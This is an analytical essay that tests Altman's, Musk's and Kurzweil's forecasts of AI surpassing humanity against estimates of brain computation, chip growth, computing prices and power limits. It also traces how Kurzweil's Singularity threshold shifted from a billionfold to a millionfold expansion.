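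We can at least test Altman's forecast in Kurzweil's units. If the world's AI chips keep multiplying 2.5-fold a year, their peak speed will be about 6 × 10^23 cps at the end of 2028. Eight billion brains at 10^16 cps come to 8 × 10^25, about 130 times more, so Altman is wrong if Kurzweil's figure for the brain is right. He would be right if a brain does less than about 8 × 10^13 cps, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. If we count only the tenth of brain-hours that go into paid work, the limit rises to about 8 × 10^14, close to the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. Altman's forecast is therefore not absurd, but whether it comes true depends on which human total he means.

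Altman had made a more measurable forecast two months earlier. *Output per frontier AI model*, a web page that collects such figures, quotes him as saying in December 2025 that one company's models would produce "more tokens per day than all of humanity put together", and then ten and a hundred times as many. He estimated that an AI company was then producing something like 10 trillion tokens a day. If a person speaks and writes about 16,000 words a day, or 21,000 tokens, eight billion people produce about 170 trillion, so a company would need to increase its output about seventeenfold. This forecast is fairly easy to check, but a token count treats small talk and proofs equally and leaves out everything that people think without saying.

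Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock in Davos on 22 January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be no later than 2027 (World Economic Forum, 2026). He said it would probably be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031, but prefaced this by saying that he didn't know what would happen in ten years.

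"Collectively" suggests joint ability, which would be a far more demanding standard than Kurzweil's. AI would have to outdo the best people in every field working together, with their laboratories and computers. Musk does not say how anyone would tell whether it had. Earlier in the conversation he gives a formula for the economic output of robots, which is their average productivity times their number. This is sensible because the goods that robots make can be added up, but he offers no such formula for intelligence.

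If Musk meant a sum of human brains, his date looks early. At the present rate of growth, the world's AI chips would reach a combined 10^26 cps in about 2034. He also told Fink that electrical power was the limiting factor and that manufacturers might soon make more chips than anyone could power.

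## Why a billion, and why did the figure later become a million?

Kurzweil expected that, from the early 2030s, the world would build as much computing capacity each year as all human brains have, but he put the Singularity more than a decade later. The reason he gives in chapter 3 is that the state of computing in the early 2030s "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He doesn't say how large an expansion has to be to count as profound, or why a thousandfold would fall short. In later statements he changed the billion to a million, again without explaining the choice, but kept the 2045 date.

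### Why not the early 2030s?

AI Impacts objects that if the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen when yearly output reaches a billion times all human intelligence. It also questions why the events of the mid-2040s would transform human life profoundly but those of the early 2030s would not.

World population took almost fifty years to grow from four billion to eight billion, but in Kurzweil's scenario manufacturers add as much computing capacity as all living human brains combined in a single year. To reach his figure for the mid-2040s, yearly output has to grow tenfold about every seventeen months, so by 2034 the world would be adding more than ten times humanity's capacity each year. He also thinks that machines with humanity's capacity would be more powerful than humanity, because they can share skills and run continuously. Anyone who accepts this, and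 measures intelligence in calculations per second (cps) as he does, should expect the early 2030s to be extremely disruptive.

Kurzweil could reply that other technologies need time to catch up, but on his own timetable the main ones are ready before the early 2030s, and only the quantity of computing still has to grow. In 2001 he wrote that the Singularity would result from the interplay of many technological revolutions, not from computing alone. But in his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s and AI to reach human level by the end of that decade.

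He also gives a different test there. Machines that match human intelligence are "just the precursor", he says. They would then redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles, and the Singularity would come when unenhanced people could no longer follow the progress. Redesign takes time, which explains why there would be a delay but not how long it would last. People might lose track when machines had ten times humanity's capacity, or ten thousand times. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that technology already produces results beyond human understanding for some tasks.

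### Possible defences of the billion

The billion could be a margin for error, though Kurzweil doesn't treat it as one. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so a cautious forecaster might wait until machines seem to be far ahead. A factor of a billion would be just enough to cover the highest of the estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop. If a brain needed 10^25 cps, the figure for simulating its chemistry, the 10^35 cps of the mid-2040s would still equal ten billion brains. But when Kurzweil considers whether he has underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, he delays the Singularity by about eight years. If the billion were a margin, such an error would use up part of it without changing the date.

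AI Impacts allows that a billion could serve as an upper bound, a level by which some disruption should already have happened. This is easier to defend than a date because it doesn't require knowing which multiple causes the disruption. It is also a much weaker claim, since a disruption in 2032 would be consistent with it. It still assumes that the necessary software arrives. Without that software, the world could pass the billion in Vinge's scenario where nothing "wakes up". At Kurzweil's current pace of price improvement, with a trillion dollars of spending a year, output doesn't reach a billion times the human total until about 2076, so the bound would hardly restrict the forecast.

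A more promising defence is that the billion is a convention. An exponential curve has no natural landmark, so anyone who wants a date has to choose a level, much as lawmakers choose the age of adulthood. Kurzweil comes close to this defence in *Kurzweil, Ray*, a page on the website of the management writer Tom Peters. He says that information technology improves by a factor of a billion in 25 to 30 years, and he calls a gain of that size "rather transformative".

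The choice of a billion is harmless only if other round numbers give similar dates, just as choosing 18 as the age of adulthood does little harm because 17 and 19 are close by. The table shows when a year's output, at a trillion dollars of spending, would reach different multiples of the all-human total. The chapter 3 column assumes that output equals the total in 2032 and grows steadily to a billion times that amount in 2045.

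| Multiple of the all-human total | Chapter 3 figures | Appendix formula | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2026 | 2036 |
| A thousand | 2036 | 2034 | 2049 |
| A million | 2040 | 2041 | 2062 |
| A billion | 2045 | 2048 | 2076 |

On the chapter 3 figures, choosing a thousandfold instead of a billionfold would bring the Singularity forward by nine years. That is a fairly small change for a forecast made forty years ahead, so the choice of a billion looks reasonable. But if computing improves at the pace Kurzweil reported in 2024, with a constant doubling time of sixteen months, the same change brings the date forward by 27 years, and the choice becomes decisive. With a thousandfold threshold, his newer price trend would put the date around 2049, quite close to his forecast.

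### The figure from 1999 to 2024

Kurzweil used the figure of a billion before he attached it to 2045. In his 1999 book he expected a $1,000 computer to match one human brain around 2020 and then double in capacity every year, matching the population of the United States by 2048 and a trillion brains by 2060. Around 2099, one cent would buy a billion times the capacity of everyone on Earth. These dates follow from the doubling, since 28 doublings from 2020 give about 270 million brains and 40 give about a trillion. But this billion compares humanity with one cent's worth of computing, half a century after 2045. Under the accelerating formula he published two years later, a cent would have bought that much around 2075.

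In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil gives the milestones for 2023, 2037 and 2049 that he repeated in the 2005 appendix, and adds that one cent will buy the human race's capacity around 2059. None of these milestones involves a billion times that capacity. He also says that by the end of the century nonbiological intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than human intelligence, but he can't have taken that number from the formula. Under the formula, $1,000 would buy about 10^32 times the human total by 2100, which is a hundred million times more than a trillion trillion.

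(The essay's own date is slightly uncertain. Kurzweil's website dates it January 2001, while the 2004 reprint of Kurzweil's essay gives 7 March 2001 for its first publication. Molloy (2001), in *Re*, a mailing-list message of 24 February, had already copied out a "book précis" by Kurzweil with the same opening and the title "The Singularity is Near".)

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, finally dates the billion, to 2045, but it also contains larger numbers. On the front flap, the publisher describes an era in which our intelligence becomes "trillions of times more powerful than it is today". In chapter 3 Kurzweil again writes of trillions of trillions, this time for intelligence built with nanotechnology. In his questions and answers he gives the billion for 2045 and, in the next reply, imagines a civilisation whose intelligence has grown "trillions-fold". These statements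 can all be true, because the billion applies to a particular year and the larger numbers to some later time. By his formula, yearly output passes a trillion times the human total in 2055. Still, the book gives more than one figure for the size of the expansion at the Singularity.

By 2011 the billion referred to a different comparison. In IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), a short notice from a technology think tank, Kurzweil expects that by 2045 we will have expanded the intelligence of "our human machine civilization" a billionfold. This compares the combined intelligence of people and machines with its starting level. Including machines hardly changes that starting level, because the world's general-purpose computers equalled only about 640 human brains in 2007. But the new comparison counts all the machines in use, while the original counted only one year's production.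 In the undated remark that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, Kurzweil gives the same multiple for "our effective intelligence" and says that we will achieve it "by merging".

Kurzweil later spoke of millions instead of a billion, saying in a 2022 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman (transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*) that by 2045 we would multiply our intelligence "many millions fold". He had just discussed the growth of computing, and added that gains from better software multiply the gains from hardware. Later in the conversation he said that a person's neocortex has 300 million modules and that we could multiply that number by ten, a hundred, a thousand or a million. His million therefore sometimes refers to the number of modules and sometimes to the amount of intelligence.

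In the 2024 book he writes of "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us" and of extending our minds "many millions-fold". His publisher rounds this down to a millionfold on the cover, as Kurzweil did in a TED talk reported by NAB Amplify, a website for broadcasters.

| Year | Multiple | What grows | What Kurzweil compares it with | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A billion | Computing that one cent buys | All human brains | About 2099 |
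| 2001 | Trillions of trillions | Nonbiological intelligence | Human intelligence | By 2100 |
| 2005 | A billion | Machine intelligence created in one year | All human intelligence in 2005 | 2045 |
| 2011 | A billion | Intelligence of the human-machine civilisation | The same civilisation earlier | 2045 |
| 2022 | Many millions | "Our intelligence" | Not stated | 2045 |
| 2024 | Millions | Computing power of people who merge with AI | What their biology gave them | 2045 |

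*The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book in The New Republic, calls Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". The table supports the claim that it is somewhat hard to pin down, but nothing in these statements suggests that he intends the vagueness.

### A person instead of all humanity

The 2005 ratio is one year's machine output divided by the capacity of all human brains, while the 2024 ratio is an augmented person's capacity divided by that person's own biological capacity. This change need not alter the number, because a billionfold expansion for humanity is also a billionfold expansion for the average person. If ten billion people shared 10^35 cps equally, each would have 10^25 cps, a billion times the 10^16 cps of one brain.

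So the change from a billion to a million is a thousandfold reduction if everyone receives an equal share of all the machines. It might be no reduction if only a thousandth of the machines extend people's minds and the rest run as separate AI systems. Kurzweil doesn't say which he has in mind, but he insists that people will merge with AI rather than compete with it, so one would expect him to devote more than a thousandth of the machines to extending people's minds.

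The new ratio also doesn't specify how many people must reach it. Ten thousand people with a millionfold extension would have as much capacity as humanity has now, and a single person could meet the definition while everyone else's life stayed much the same. In the Fridman conversation, Kurzweil expects wide access and compares brain extensions to mobile phones, which were expensive and worked badly at first but which billions of people now own. That forecast about adoption is separate from the millionfold figure.

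The 2005 threshold required only machines, but the 2024 definition also requires a working connection between machines and brains. Kurzweil told Fridman that existing brain implants, such as those from Musk's company Neuralink, lack the bandwidth, and that tiny robots in the brain would have to provide it. We can't predict from the price of computing when such robots will work. A person could also rent 10^22 cps, a million times a brain's capacity, and use it through a keyboard without merging with anything. Kurzweil says that a phone already amplifies our intelligence, so he needs some rule for when outside computing becomes part of a person's mind.

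The new definition gives Kurzweil a better answer to AI Impacts. His publisher says on the cover of the 2024 book that AI will vastly outstrip people by almost every measure during the 2030s. Good and Vinge would have treated that as the turning point, but Kurzweil can now say that the Singularity comes later because people have not yet fully merged with the machines. However, he expects the first connections to the neocortex in the 2030s, and he says the nonbiological part of our minds will by then provide thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He doesn't explain why a millionfold expansion of a person's mind is the Singularity and a thousandfold one isn't, so a version of the original objection still applies.

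### Does a million fit the price of computing better?

A millionfold extension of one brain takes 10^22 cps. In 2001 Kurzweil thought one cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry could do about that much, and by 2005 he had raised his estimate to a hundred million times the human brain. Nobody sells such circuitry, so the price trend of ordinary chips is a better guide to cost.

The table uses Kurzweil's newer figures of 1.3 × 10^14 cps for $1,000 in 2023 and a doubling every sixteen months. It compares the price his 2005 calculation needed with the prices needed for several versions of the millionfold claim.

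| Claim | cps needed | cps the money buys in 2045 | Shortfall in 2045 | Year the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys the capacity of all human brains | 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 8 million times | 2076 |
| $1,000 buys one person a millionfold extension | 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 800 times | 2058 |
| $1 trillion buys it for eight billion people | 8 × 10^31 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 7,000 times | 2062 |
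| $1 million buys it for one person | 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 | None | 2045 |

The newer claim clearly fits better. Its shortfall is a thousand to ten thousand times smaller, and it would come true within two decades of 2045 instead of three. A rich person could have a millionfold extension on schedule for about $830,000, but buying one for everybody at that price would cost more than fifty times today's world economy. People might share machines through a cloud service. If each person used the full extension only 1 per cent of the time, the cost per person would fall to about $8,300.

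The fit is worse on independent price data. If the average AI chip's performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the pace Epoch AI measured, a millionfold extension will cost about $20 million in 2045, and $1,000 will not buy one until 2069.

Better software could make up the 800-fold shortfall in about six and a half years if the computation a task needs kept halving every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers found for language models. The old claim would need about fifteen years of the same progress. However, more efficient software would give a person the abilities that go with a millionfold extension without the million times the cps that Kurzweil's definition requires.

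Power is a harder limit than price. With today's chips, 10^22 cps would draw almost 3 gigawatts, the output of several large power-station units. If efficiency improves by 43 per cent a year until 2045, each extended person would still need about 3 megawatts, roughly what 2,500 American homes use. Eight billion people would need over a thousand times the world's present energy use. The newer claim is much easier to meet within physical limits than the old one. At the Landauer limit, with one bit erased per calculation, extending everyone would take about 0.2 terawatts, or 1 per cent of the world's energy use. With 350 bits erased per calculation, it would take 80 terawatts, four times what the world uses. Kurzweil would still need very different chips, but not necessarily the reversible ones that the billionfold claim required.

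### Did the slower trend change the number?

Kurzweil gives no reason for replacing the billion with a million, but a plausible explanation is slower improvement in the price of computing. In 2009 he told an interviewer for the Computer History Museum (2013) that computers would be "a billion times more powerful again" in 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. At the sixteen-month pace in his 2024 book, the gain over 25 years is about 440,000-fold, so updating the doubling time alone would lower the forecast from a billion to something near a million.

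His account of how minds will grow also fits the slower pace. If the first connections come in 2030 and give people 2,000 times their biological capacity, doubling every sixteen months would bring that to about 5 million times by 2045, consistent with "many millions-fold". If the connections come in 2035, it would reach only about 360,000 times. The assumed starting capacity is the weak part of this estimate, because on the same trend 2,000 brains' worth of computing in 2030 would cost about $4 million per person.

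There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Kurzweil writes in the same book that progress has kept to schedule, which would be odd if he had just cut his forecast by a factor of a thousand. The million also appeared before the slowdown, in his 2001 essay, where he describes scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and then writes, "This, then, is the Singularity". He may have gone back to an older picture of what happens to a person's mind and dropped the calculation about the world's output.

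The speed of electronics is a less likely source of the million figure. Kurzweil says that neurons work at several hundred cycles a second and digital circuits at several billion, a ratio of about ten million. But he had already written in 2001 that electronic circuits were more than ten million times faster than neurons, so the ratio can't explain why a millionfold expansion should arrive in 2045.
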